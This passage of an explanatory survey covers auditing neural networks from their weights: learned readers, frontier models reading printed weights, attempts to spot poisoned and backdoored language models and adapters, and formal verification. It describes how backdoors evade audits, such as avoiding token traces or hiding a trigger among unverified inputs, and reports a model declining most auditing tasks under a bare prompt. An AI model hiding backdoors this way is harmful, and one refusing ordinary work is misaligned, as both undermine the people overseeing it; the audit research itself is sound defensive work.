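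The adapter seems to draw out information that the running model already has, since adding a single fixed vector at one layer of Qwen3-14B more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. The method therefore depends on the model's ability to put its behaviour into words, a weakness it shares with the rank-truncation method for questioning a simplified model.

### Networks from outside the zoo

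Every reader in this section learns from examples, and its accuracy on a new network depends on how closely that network resembles them. The table compares results on held-out networks from the zoo with results on networks that differ in some important way. The introspection adapter's figures are for Qwen3-14B with several categories of training behaviour, and count correct descriptions in single answers.

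| Reader | Measure | Similar networks | Different networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | Kendall's τ | 0.93 | 0.68–0.75 (other datasets) |
| Universal Weight Encoder | Kendall's τ | 0.80 | 0.75 (larger architectures) |
| W2T, on faces | AUROC | 0.90 | 0.89 (a neighbouring base model) |
| Introspection adapter | Correct answers | 64% | About 10% (AuditBench) |

The two readers whose performance dropped least were tested on the mildest changes. The larger architectures in Kozyra and Bronstein's test came from the same team as the smaller ones and used the same dataset and 12 training recipes. W2T was tested on a move from adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to adapters for version 1.5, and Han and colleagues had trained both sets.

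In a harder test, Unterthiner and colleagues applied a predictor trained on their small CIFAR-10 networks to 216 ResNets that another team had built. Because the architectures differed, the predictor could use only the statistics of the final layer. Kendall's τ with test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three widths of ResNet, so the predictor put between 64% and 80% of pairs in the right order. The missing layers can't explain most of the drop in performance, since the final layer's statistics alone had given an R² of 0.94 on the small networks. The predictions also matched the ResNets' training accuracy slightly better than their test accuracy. Training and test accuracy were almost equal in the small networks, so the predictor could not have learned to tell them apart.

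WeightCLIP also performs much worse on unfamiliar data. Asefaw and colleagues took six datasets outside the ResNet-18 zoo and chose the closest network for each. These networks averaged 26% accuracy, barely above the 23% or so expected from guessing. Some of the failure was unavoidable because the datasets have different numbers of classes. After one pass of further training, the chosen networks averaged 56%, against 44% for networks trained from scratch, so the matches were still useful as starting points. But an auditor who used WeightCLIP to identify an unfamiliar training set would get the nearest familiar one instead.

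More variety in the zoo helps up to a point. With Qwen3-14B, increasing the categories of behaviour from one to seven raised the introspection adapter's success on similar models from 21% to 64%. On AuditBench, its success rose from 2% to 10% with five categories and then levelled off. But adding 100 models with harmless roles, such as a medical expert who stresses safety, to the zoo for Llama 3.3 70B lowered the share of correct descriptions for some misaligned AuditBench models from about 41% to 26%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples biased the adapter against reporting harmful behaviour.

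Cost limits how closely a model zoo can resemble the model being audited. A developer can fine-tune hundreds of copies of a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA, but nobody can afford to train hundreds of models of that size from scratch. Learned readers are therefore most practical for adapters and fine-tunes of a known base model, where the auditor can make new examples cheaply and set aside some made by another team for the final test.

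## Asking a general-purpose language model to read raw weights

Weight Oracles and introspection adapters need hundreds or thousands of example networks before they can describe a new one. An auditor can avoid collecting these examples by printing a network's weights as text and asking a frontier language model what the network does. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could answer such questions without any training for the task, and that it also repaired faulty networks and wrote working ones from scratch. The paper calls all of this work weight-space programming.

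Their best-known test used four small networks that play the video games Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Astra received each network's 17,253 weights as rows of numbers, with no tools and no list of candidate games, and named all four games. It also identified the shapes drawn by three diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It described every shape as an outline, although the models draw filled shapes.

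Two further tests used language models. In one, Astra received only the middle layers of three models that predict text one character at a time. It worked out that they had learned from Python code, English and romaji (Japanese in Latin letters), and it listed exactly the heads that copy earlier text. It found the heads by multiplying weight matrices, a method Elhage and colleagues had used but nobody had mentioned to it. In the other test, Astra had to say which of two fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, was sycophantic (prone to flattering and agreeing with its user). It failed in all four attempts, and succeeded only when it could write prompts and look at the models' attention patterns on them.

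The table gives the results as Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists them, with the tools allowed in each test.

| Task | Networks | Python | Forward passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game | Four, with 17,253 weights each | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape | Three, with 23,824 weights each | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Name the training language | Three, with 7.2 million weights each | Yes | No | 6 of 6 attempts |
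| List the copying heads | The same three | Yes | No | Exact for all three |
| Pick the sycophantic model | Pairs with 270 million weights per model | Yes | No | 0 of 4 attempts |
| The same, with attention patterns | Three such pairs | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 pairs |

The post's title says that language models read weights "natively", but this describes only the top two rows, as the programmer Matthew Honnibal pointed out within a day. The samples are also small. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing complete logs but notes that some of their claims rest on three or four correct answers.

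### Four explanations

Takehi and colleagues describe an ability "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". If they are right, a language model should be able to read networks unlike any it has seen and learn both how they behave and what their inputs look like.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, replies that a good human researcher could do the same. Three lines of Python turn a game network's first layer into a heatmap, and most of the games are easy to recognise from their heatmaps. By this reasoning, reading weights should work when the inputs form a labelled picture and fail when the answer depends on later layers.

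The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called Astra "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky". If he is right, Astra should succeed wherever researchers already have a technique that works, such as the matrix products that reveal copying heads. It should also do much better with a calculator and fail on the problems that human researchers can't solve.

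Ahmed proposes a less flattering explanation, that the language model combines local arithmetic with memories of famous datasets. If so, it would get the statistics right but the names wrong for any network trained on unfamiliar data.

These explanations overlap, and different ones could be true of different tasks. Several groups ran tests within two weeks that help to separate them.

### What the first layer gives away

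The game networks take a 10 by 10 grid with five channels, which gives them 500 inputs. Each input has 32 outgoing weights, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are in the first layer. The prompt also labelled the channels, for example as the agent, moving objects or obstacles.

To draw the heatmap, Goedecke squares the 32 weights leaving each input, adds the squares, and uses the square root of the sum as that input's brightness. If each input had only two weights, an input with weights 0.6 and −0.8 would get a brightness of 1, and one with 0.03 and 0.04 would get 0.05.

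The bright cells show where objects appeared during training. A training step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input, so if the ball never enters a cell, the ball input for that cell is always 0 and its weights keep their small starting values. In Breakout, the agent channel is bright along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. In Pac-Man, it is bright along the corridors of the maze.

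Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment in a three-day sprint. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they report that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 runs. On the diffusion models, they named the shape in 9 of 9 and 8 of 9 runs, respectively. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance. The shuffled prompts had the same labels and the same set of numbers, so the models must have been using the positions of the numbers.

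The shuffled control matters because some readers fail it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, named the game or shape in 11 of 28 cases with the real weights and 4 of 14 with shuffled ones, a small difference for samples of this size. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of the eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. An auditor who saw only its confident answers could not tell that it was guessing.

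The ability is also recent. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 networks right.

To test whether Astra reads more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up from nine holes. Astra found the three-by-three grid of holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier, less-trained network had used only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six but called the game a treasure hunt.

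Astra did much worse on the rules. In this version of Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action, but Astra concluded that the player collects moles by stepping on them. In the second game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described an agent moving down past hazards to a moving target, but it never noticed that the target fires the hazards, and it called the game Frogger every time.

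The third game was the exception. The player stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. In one run of three, Astra reasoned that these actions must do something other than move the player, because the player never leaves its row, and suggested shooting. A heatmap alone doesn't provide this inference about behaviour. Astra didn't make it in the other two runs, and in all three it missed that a shot that misses reappears on the opposite side of the screen and can hit the player.

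Most of this supports Goedecke. It is easy to read where things are on the board but usually not what the actions do, and an auditor cares mainly about the actions.

Networks can be much easier to read when they contain explicit rules. A Breakout network that Astra wrote by hand uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Goworek and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 and Astra to translate it into a Python program. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Ordinary training sets nearly every weight, so an auditor will rarely see a network that uses so few.

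### Familiar names for unfamiliar data

A classifier's weight file contains no class names. Output 4 might be "deer" or "truck", and the only way to tell from the weights is to trace its input features back to the pixels. Ahmed tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 does this or fills in names from memory.

The test used CIFAR-10, whose usual class order puts the four vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and the six animals at outputs 2 to 7. Given a network with this order, Opus 5.5 named the dataset and correctly separated vehicles from animals, using the signs of the last layer's weights.

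Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 without otherwise changing what the network does. Opus 5.5 still found that these four outputs belonged together. But it named them according to the usual CIFAR-10 order, so it labelled cars and lorries as deer and horses, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. In a separate session with the usual order, it correctly explained that the weights show which outputs pair up but not which member of a pair is which.

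This was a single run, though Ahmed's other networks produced similar mistakes. Opus 5.5 mistook networks trained on handwritten Japanese characters for classifiers of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It concluded that a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy recognised animals, and it labelled the output for trees "frog" because a green feature fed into it. When Ahmed shuffled the weights within each array, Opus 5.5's confidence that the training data was CIFAR-10 fell from 90% to 45%, but CIFAR-10 was still its best guess.

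The arithmetic in these answers was often very good. Opus 5.5 worked out from the weight file that one network had stopped training after three updates. The network stores running averages that start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each update, and many were close to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Information about how training went can therefore be easier to recover than what the network learned.

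In a larger replication with Opus 5.5, Kundu also found that the model was more reliable about a network's structure than about the name of its task or training data. Opus 5.5 correctly identified all ten untrained networks, and it included the real copying head in its answer in all 15 runs on character-level language models. But it gave "English" as the training language in every one of those runs, although only one of the three models had learned from English and the others had learned from Python and romaji. For networks that control simple physical systems, 47 of 56 answers named the well-known benchmark with the same number of inputs and outputs as the network.

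Opus 5.5's results on Kundu's Atari networks are harder to explain with a heatmap, because these networks read the game console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no spatial layout. Opus 5.5 named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. What it remembered from training could have helped here too, because public lists record which byte holds the position of the ball or the paddle in each game.

Unlike Astra, Opus 5.5 picked the sycophantic Gemma model in 6 of 6 runs without running either model. Kundu gave Opus 5.5 a Python session, the embedding matrix and the vocabulary, which let it translate directions in the weights into words. The probability of guessing correctly all six times is 1/64, or about 0.02. But the runs covered only three pairs of models, with two runs each, and if the second run on a pair always repeats the first, the probability rises to 1/8. The fine-tuned models and the model reading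 the weights also differed from those in the original test, so the embedding matrix may not be why the result changed.

### Can a language model calculate from weights?

Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its function, so a reader that relies on superficial patterns and one that calculates could both give the same answer before and after. In *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, Kumar and Najan (2026) distinguish the two by swapping the hidden units' outgoing weights while leaving the incoming weights and biases in place. In the hand-computed network from the first section, this changes the outgoing weights from 1 and −2 to −2 and 1. The layer keeps the same numbers and the same singular value, but the output when both inputs are on changes from 0 to −3.

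One test used small networks in which a shortcut predicts the class correctly about 95% of the time. The shortcut ignores which outgoing weight belongs to which unit, so exchanging those weights between units leaves its answers unchanged but makes many of them wrong. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, received the weights and had to predict the class for particular inputs. On inputs where the exchange changed the right answer, the model gave the new answer 90.6% of the time and the old one 1.0%. A preregistered replication found 87.5% and 0%, and a second open-weight model also followed the new function.

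Memory of familiar networks can't explain this, so language models can calculate with weights, but they need to write out long reasoning to do it. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen was right 42% of the time whether or not the prompt included the weights. With reasoning on, it wrote about 25,000 tokens per prompt for networks with only four inputs and eight hidden units. In a related test on a commercial model, output grew from about 690 tokens for a network with 67 parameters to 14,400 for one with 4,099. In effect, the language model writes out a forward pass, so this only loosely counts as an audit that never runs the network.

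In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) measured how quickly this becomes too much work. They trained networks on simulated patients to predict death after a brain haemorrhage and planted one unusual relationship in most of them, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. Astra had to describe the network and write a simple formula that imitated it. In some runs it had a calculator loaded with the weights, and in others the calculator could only return the network's predictions. The table shows how often Astra recovered the planted relationship, with a dash for untested combinations.

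| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The result of four out of six overstates how well Astra read the 3,457 weights unaided. It recovered the two-value relationship in only one of three runs, and its estimates of the relationship's strength ranged from zero to 2.4 times the true value. In the failed runs, Astra reported that it could not carry out the calculation it had planned. Instead, it worked out how the network behaves near one typical patient and extended that as a straight line to everyone else, which can't capture an interaction between two values.

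The right-hand column shows that Astra, when given a calculator, did equally well without seeing the weights. This is the most awkward result for anyone who wants to audit by reading weights. The networks had at most 20 inputs and smooth outputs, so they were easy to explore by testing. Testing would probably still miss a rare trigger, like the one for the 40-input unit in the first section.

Liu and Yang also found that results depended on a single paragraph of instructions. With only the system instruction "Answer the user's request", Astra declined 17 of 21 auditing and repair tasks, mostly on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. When they told it to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. A language model's poor result may reflect the prompt rather than the model's ability to read weights.

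Nanda's description predicts the large gain from a calculator, and Ahmed's predicts the wrong names. The size limit and the missed game rules don't fit the strong version of native reading well. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, repairing and writing weights, also treats the ability as real but at a very early stage.

### Finding a flaw is easier than clearing a network

The closest test to a real audit without tools is in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026). The networks had 433 parameters and classified requests for radiotherapy plans as suitable for automatic planning or needing a physicist. Opus 5.5 received the weights and a written protocol with four rules for this decision, and had to say whether the network followed the rules and, if not, where it went wrong.

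| Planted flaw | Networks | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| The network ignores one of the rules | 12 | 12 |
| A safety threshold is off by 3 gray (a unit of radiation dose) | 3 | 3 |
| A hidden trigger makes the network approve bad requests | 3 | 1 |

The flaws in the top two rows were visible in single hidden units. For example, one rule sends a request to the physicist when the request's dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the lowest dose achievable. The unit that checks this rule switches on when the shortfall reaches −10b/w gray, where b is its bias and w is one of its incoming weights. A bias of −0.26 and a weight of 1 give 2.6 gray. This unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 gray in the networks with the shifted threshold, and at 0.03 gray or less in every other network that had one.

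A simple script could also find these flaws by computing one statistic for each type, but whoever writes it has to know which flaws to look for. Opus 5.5 didn't know which flaws to look for and chose its own checks. Neither statistic found the trigger, which was active only for a narrow range of one input.

The results for healthy networks were much worse. Opus 5.5 examined five of them and cleared only two without being forced to answer. It tentatively cleared a third after the time limit had run out, reported a nonexistent flaw in the fourth, and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Clearing a network means ruling out every combination of units that might cause a flaw, while one suspicious unit can be enough to find one.

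In this case, ordinary testing detected flaws better than reading the weights did. Nusrat and Nusrat tested all 21 networks in the main panel against a coded version of the protocol in 0.4 seconds. The error counts separated every flawed network from every healthy one, but few language models come with such a precise protocol to test against.

### Can it pick out a poisoned language model?

Goworek and colleagues tried the harder problem of auditing language models from plain text. They trained two models with 190 million parameters each, one clean and one poisoned to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears, and gave an agent a folder containing both weight files. The agent could read and write files but could not run code, and it was told that exactly one model was poisoned. In one version of the test, the poisoned examples were spread throughout training, and in another, they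 appeared only in extra training at the end.

They also trained adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Two gave it harmless personalities, such as talking as if to a child, and two malicious ones made it lie or run a scam. The agent had to identify the malicious adapter in a pair. In the hardest test, one adapter was harmless and the other had a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help.

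In every test, a guess has a 50% chance of being right. The last column gives the probability of scoring at least this well by guessing.

| What the agent had to find | Reader | Correct | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | Astra | 10 of 10 | 0.001 |
| Model poisoned throughout training | Qwen3.8-27B | 23 of 28 | 0.0005 |
| Model poisoned at the end | Astra | 7 of 10 | 0.17 |
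| Model poisoned at the end | Qwen3.8-27B | 8 of 21 | 0.91 |
| Malicious adapter | Astra | 23 of 32 | 0.01 |
| Malicious adapter | Qwen3.8-27B | 14 of 32 | 0.81 |
| Backdoored adapter, high reasoning effort | Astra | 13 of 32 | 0.89 |
| Backdoored adapter, extra-high effort | Astra | 17 of 32 | 0.43 |

Someone flipping a coin would match or beat Astra's 7 of 10 with probability 0.17, or about one time in six. Ten coin flips can turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. Exactly seven guesses are right in 120 of them, eight in 45, nine in 10 and all ten in 1, which adds up to 176. The same calculation for 23 of 32 gives 0.01, which is hard to attribute to luck.

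Qwen's score of 23 out of 28 leaves out four runs that reached the turn limit before answering. If those count as failures, its score is 23 out of 32, and the probability of scoring at least this well by chance rises from 0.0005 to 0.01.

In these tests, Astra never found the trigger keyword or described what the poison did. For the model poisoned throughout training, it pointed to the same evidence in all ten runs. A few special tokens that rarely occur in normal text had trained embeddings in the poisoned model but looked untrained in the clean one. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but Goworek and colleagues think they came from the gibberish, which draws on the whole vocabulary.

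This is the same kind of trace as in the game heatmaps, where inputs that never occur keep their starting weights. The trace is useful evidence about the training data, but an attacker could avoid leaving it by making the model respond with ordinary words. For the model poisoned at the end, Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that the extra training had taught the model to stop writing early.

The small probabilities are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all ten runs examined the same pair of models. They show that Astra reads this pair consistently, not that it would succeed on another. If the poisoned model had stood out because of some accident of its training, Astra could still have scored 10 of 10. The adapter test has a milder version of this problem, since its two harmless and two malicious adapters form only four mixed pairs. Any irrelevant property that ranks the four adapters,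 such as their size in a particular layer, has a one in six chance of placing both malicious ones first.

A better test would use dozens of separately trained pairs and include some in which both models are clean. In real audits, the auditor often has only one model and hasn't been told that something is wrong with it. Judging by the healthy clinical networks, false alarms could be a serious problem.

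### How much text is a model?

Most of the networks in these tests are tiny because printing weights as text takes so many tokens. Kundu found that a network with 13,586 weights took 62,900 tokens to print to three decimal places, or 4.6 per weight. Writing each weight as a whole number of thousandths, so that −0.125 becomes −125, cut this to 35,800 tokens, or 2.6 per weight.

| Network | Weights | Tokens at 2.6 per weight |
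|---|---|---|
| Game network | 17,253 | 45,000 |
| Poisoned language model | 190 million | 490 million |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 2.1 billion |
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 70 billion | 182 billion |

Kundu paid $4 per million input tokens for Opus 5.5. At that price, giving it the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B as text would cost about $8,300 each time. Opus 5.5 would also have to fit the text into its context, the amount it can take in at one time, and then calculate with the weights.

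The agents in the poisoning tests therefore read only a small part of each file. The Qwen runs that reached the turn limit had used about 10 million input tokens, while reading both models in full would take nearly a billion, so the agent saw at most about 1% of the weights. It could not have found a backdoor in the rest, however well it could read weights.

An agent that can run code avoids this limit, because it can load the file and print only the results it needs. Fatih Bulut published two posts in November describing successful audits, but according to Goworek and colleagues, these involved much smaller networks or let the agent use Python. Astra also had Python when it found the copying heads. On models of realistic size, then, the language model mostly chooses and runs weight-analysis methods, such as matrix products and singular value decompositions, and interprets the results.

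## What can be calculated for all inputs, and what can stay hidden

A language model that reads weights can be wrong, so someone has to check its answers. For some questions, an auditor can instead use the weights to calculate an answer that holds for every possible input. This calculation is easy for one unit, but it soon requires a lot of computation for a whole network, and an attacker may be able to design a network that defeats it.

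Take one ReLU unit with two inputs, each of which can be any number from 0 to 1:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

Both weights are positive, so the output is largest when both inputs are 1, which gives 0.5. The output is 0 whenever the inputs add up to 1.5 or less, so its range is 0 to 0.5.

Now suppose that all inputs are equally likely. They fill a square of area 1, and the unit is on only in the corner where x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5. That corner is a right triangle with two sides of length 0.5, so its area is 1/8 and the unit is on for one input in eight. The output rises evenly from 0 along the triangle's long side to 0.5 at the point (1, 1), so the region under its graph is a pyramid. The average output is the pyramid's volume, a third of its base area times its height, which is 1/3 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/48, or about 0.021.

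The range, the frequency and the average all came from two weights and a bias. In a deep network all three are hard to calculate, and researchers use different methods for each.

### Interval bounds

The simplest way to extend the range calculation is to push an interval through the network one layer at a time. In the form given by *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), each interval has a centre and a radius, and a layer with weights W and biases b changes them as follows:

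new centre = W × old centre + b

new radius = |W| × old radius

Here |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The ReLU is then applied to both ends of each interval. In the example, both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The weighted sum has centre −0.5 and radius 1, so it lies between −1.5 and 0.5. The ReLU turns this into 0 to 0.5, which is the exact range.

The interval method stops being exact at the second layer. In the hand-computed network from the first section, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The output is h₁ − 2h₂, so the method gives a range of −2 to 2, but the true range is 0 to 1. The method allows for h₁ being 0 while h₂ is 1, which can't happen because both units add up the same two inputs. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes loose bounds in general to interval arithmetic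 ignoring dependencies between the values it combines.

The looseness compounds with depth, even without ReLUs. Suppose each layer only rotates a two-dimensional vector by 45 degrees, and both coordinates start between −1 and 1. A rotated square no longer fits its old box, so the method draws a new box √2 times as wide, then rotates that box at the next layer. After 20 layers, the computed interval is −1,024 to 1,024, but the true range is still −1 to 1 because the rotations add up to two and a half full turns. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that this kind of growth is exponential in the number of layers. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found that, in untrained image classifiers, extra depth loosens the bounds exponentially and extra width only polynomially.

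A loose bound is still valid, so if the interval for a dangerous output stays below the danger level, the auditor has a proof and can stop. But *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks the method as the fastest and loosest of the main ones, and notes that its bounds often become too wide to be useful on deep networks.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact range of the output. In the hand-computed network, the sum going into h₁ is never negative, so only h₂ can switch. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is x₁ + x₂. If x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, the output is 2 − x₁ − x₂. In both cases the output lies between 0 and 1. Each case involves only linear formulas, which computers handle well, but a network with k uncertain units can have 2ᵏ cases.

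In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver that makes these splits only when it has to. They tried it on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, so each had up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases to check. The solver could ignore many of the units, and it proved several properties, including that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

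Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem, deciding whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits, is NP-complete. A single forward pass can check a proposed input, but finding one can be as hard as solving any logic puzzle made of clauses like "a or b or not c". A network can encode such a puzzle by using 1 for true and 0 for false, with extra units to rule out inputs strictly between them. For each clause, a few ReLU units can calculate the smaller of 1 and a + b + (1 − c), which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Another unit adds up the results. With 50 clauses, the output can reach 50 only if some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method can.

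An auditor usually wants to prove that no bad input exists. This is the problem of deciding whether one exists, with the yes and no answers swapped. This version is coNP-complete, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that it is the one today's exact verifiers solve.

Small networks can be hard too. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves it for deep networks with a single input and only four units per layer. Calculating how often a network violates a property is no easier. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that counting the inputs that violate a property, the general version of the 1/8 above, is complete for #P, a class at least as hard as NP. It also gives a randomised method for approximating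 the count, with a guaranteed limit on how often the estimate is wrong.

### What a worst-case result means for a trained network

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size. Unless P = NP, no method is fast on every network, but an auditor can't use this result to predict how long a particular trained network will take. The aircraft networks, for example, turned out to be manageable.

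*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes a result by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average, even when random noise perturbs every weight and bias. The hard networks are therefore not rare exceptions. However, trained networks are not noisy copies of logic puzzles, so this result also leaves open how hard they are to verify. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that brute-force enumeration is essentially optimal in how its running time grows with the number of inputs, and concludes that practical tools need heuristics.

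The worst case matters more when the network comes from an attacker, because someone hiding a backdoor has a reason to make the network hard to verify, which ordinary training is not designed to do.

Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and combines case splitting with bounds that track how values depend on each other. The benchmarks included vision transformers. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

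Many tools analyse a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to the limit can count as a violation on one machine and not on another. In 2026 the organisers began counting a counterexample against a claimed proof only if it broke the property exactly in a fixed reference run.

A larger difficulty for auditors is that every proof needs a precise statement of the property being checked. Engineers could describe the aircraft problem in feet and seconds. For an image classifier, a typical statement is that no tiny change to one given picture alters its label. Nobody has a formula for "a harmful answer to a prompt", so exact verification has few useful properties to check in a language model, however fast the tools become.

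### Proofs built from an explanation

If an auditor understands how a network works, a proof may not need to cover every case separately. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP. Each model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could also run them all and compare the results with the proofs.

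They first worked out the mechanism, using the query-key and output-value tables described in the section on matrix products. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The query-key table is nearly rank one, with a largest singular value of around 7,800 and a second of around 13.

Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 programs that take a model's weights and return an accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach. The table shows some of these programs, with averages over all 151 models.

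| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers and take the worst case for each part | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick described below | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the direct path from input to output | 2 million | 63.3% |
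| The same, limiting the leftover error with the SVD alone | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof uses the fact that, because attention averages, a model that is right on every sequence made from the largest number, the last number and one other number in the input must also be right on the full input. This leaves far fewer cases to check, and with precomputed tables each check takes little compute.

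Like interval bounds, the proofs that need less computation lose accuracy because they take the worst case of each part of a sum separately, even when the parts are related. Suppose the model's margin of safety is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number. For one value of that number, the first part is 5 and the second is within 0.1 of 0. For another, the first is 0 and the second is within 0.1 of 5. The true margin is at least 4.9, but adding the separate worst cases gives −0.1, and the proof fails. The averaging trick takes the second part's average for each value of the number and moves it into the first part, so only the leftover 0.1 needs a separate worst case. In the experiment, this doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

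Each program comes with a mathematical argument that, for any model of this type, its result is never above the model's true accuracy, so a mistaken explanation makes the guarantee weaker but not false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. Gross and colleagues found some support for this, since proofs that treated a model's query-key table as a single piece gave better guarantees the closer the table was to being one.

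"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies compounding structureless errors as the obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models. Simplifying each of the matrices behind the query-key table separately added little actual error. But a proof has to assume that the parts left out combine in the worst possible way, and this made the guarantee useless. This happened in a model with a single layer, and real models have dozens, along with MLPs.

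A guarantee about accuracy also does little to rule out backdoors. The 95.3% proof allows mistakes on about 790,000 sequences, and a backdoor could use just one of them as its trigger.

### Estimating an average without sampling

Proofs are difficult because they must allow for the worst combination of everything unexplained. ARC, whose method for estimating average outputs is described in the first section, aims for a best guess instead. It starts from the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out in 2022. This means treating two quantities as independent until there is a reason not to, then revising the estimate.

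The unit from the start of this section is on for 1/8 of inputs. A second unit, max(0, 0.5 − x₁ − x₂), is on in the opposite corner, also for 1/8 of inputs. If we presume the two are independent, we estimate that both are on for 1/64 of inputs. But their weights are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so one sum falls by exactly as much as the other rises. Someone who notices this can correct the estimate to 0. The first estimate was reasonable but wrong, and a proof would not have allowed it.

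The same approach can estimate an average output. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 1/6. If we assume it follows a bell curve with those values, a standard formula gives an average output of 0.0218 after the ReLU, compared with the true 0.0208. Under the same assumption, the unit is on for 11% of inputs, compared with the true 12.5%. The estimates are off because the sum of two uniform numbers doesn't exactly follow a bell curve.

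ARC's method, cumulant propagation, does this for whole layers and also tracks how far the activations depart from bell curves. Cumulants are statistics that include means, covariances and higher-order terms, and the higher-order terms are all zero for a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants, up to a chosen order K, from those of the previous layer.

For random networks of fixed depth with n units per layer, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves that the best version of its method takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach an error of about ε, for small enough ε, while random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, though the experiments used ReLUs. The hundredfold saving mentioned earlier was for four hidden layers of 256 units. At the same width, the method beat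 sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, but with eight it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not seriously optimised the code.

### Rare outputs

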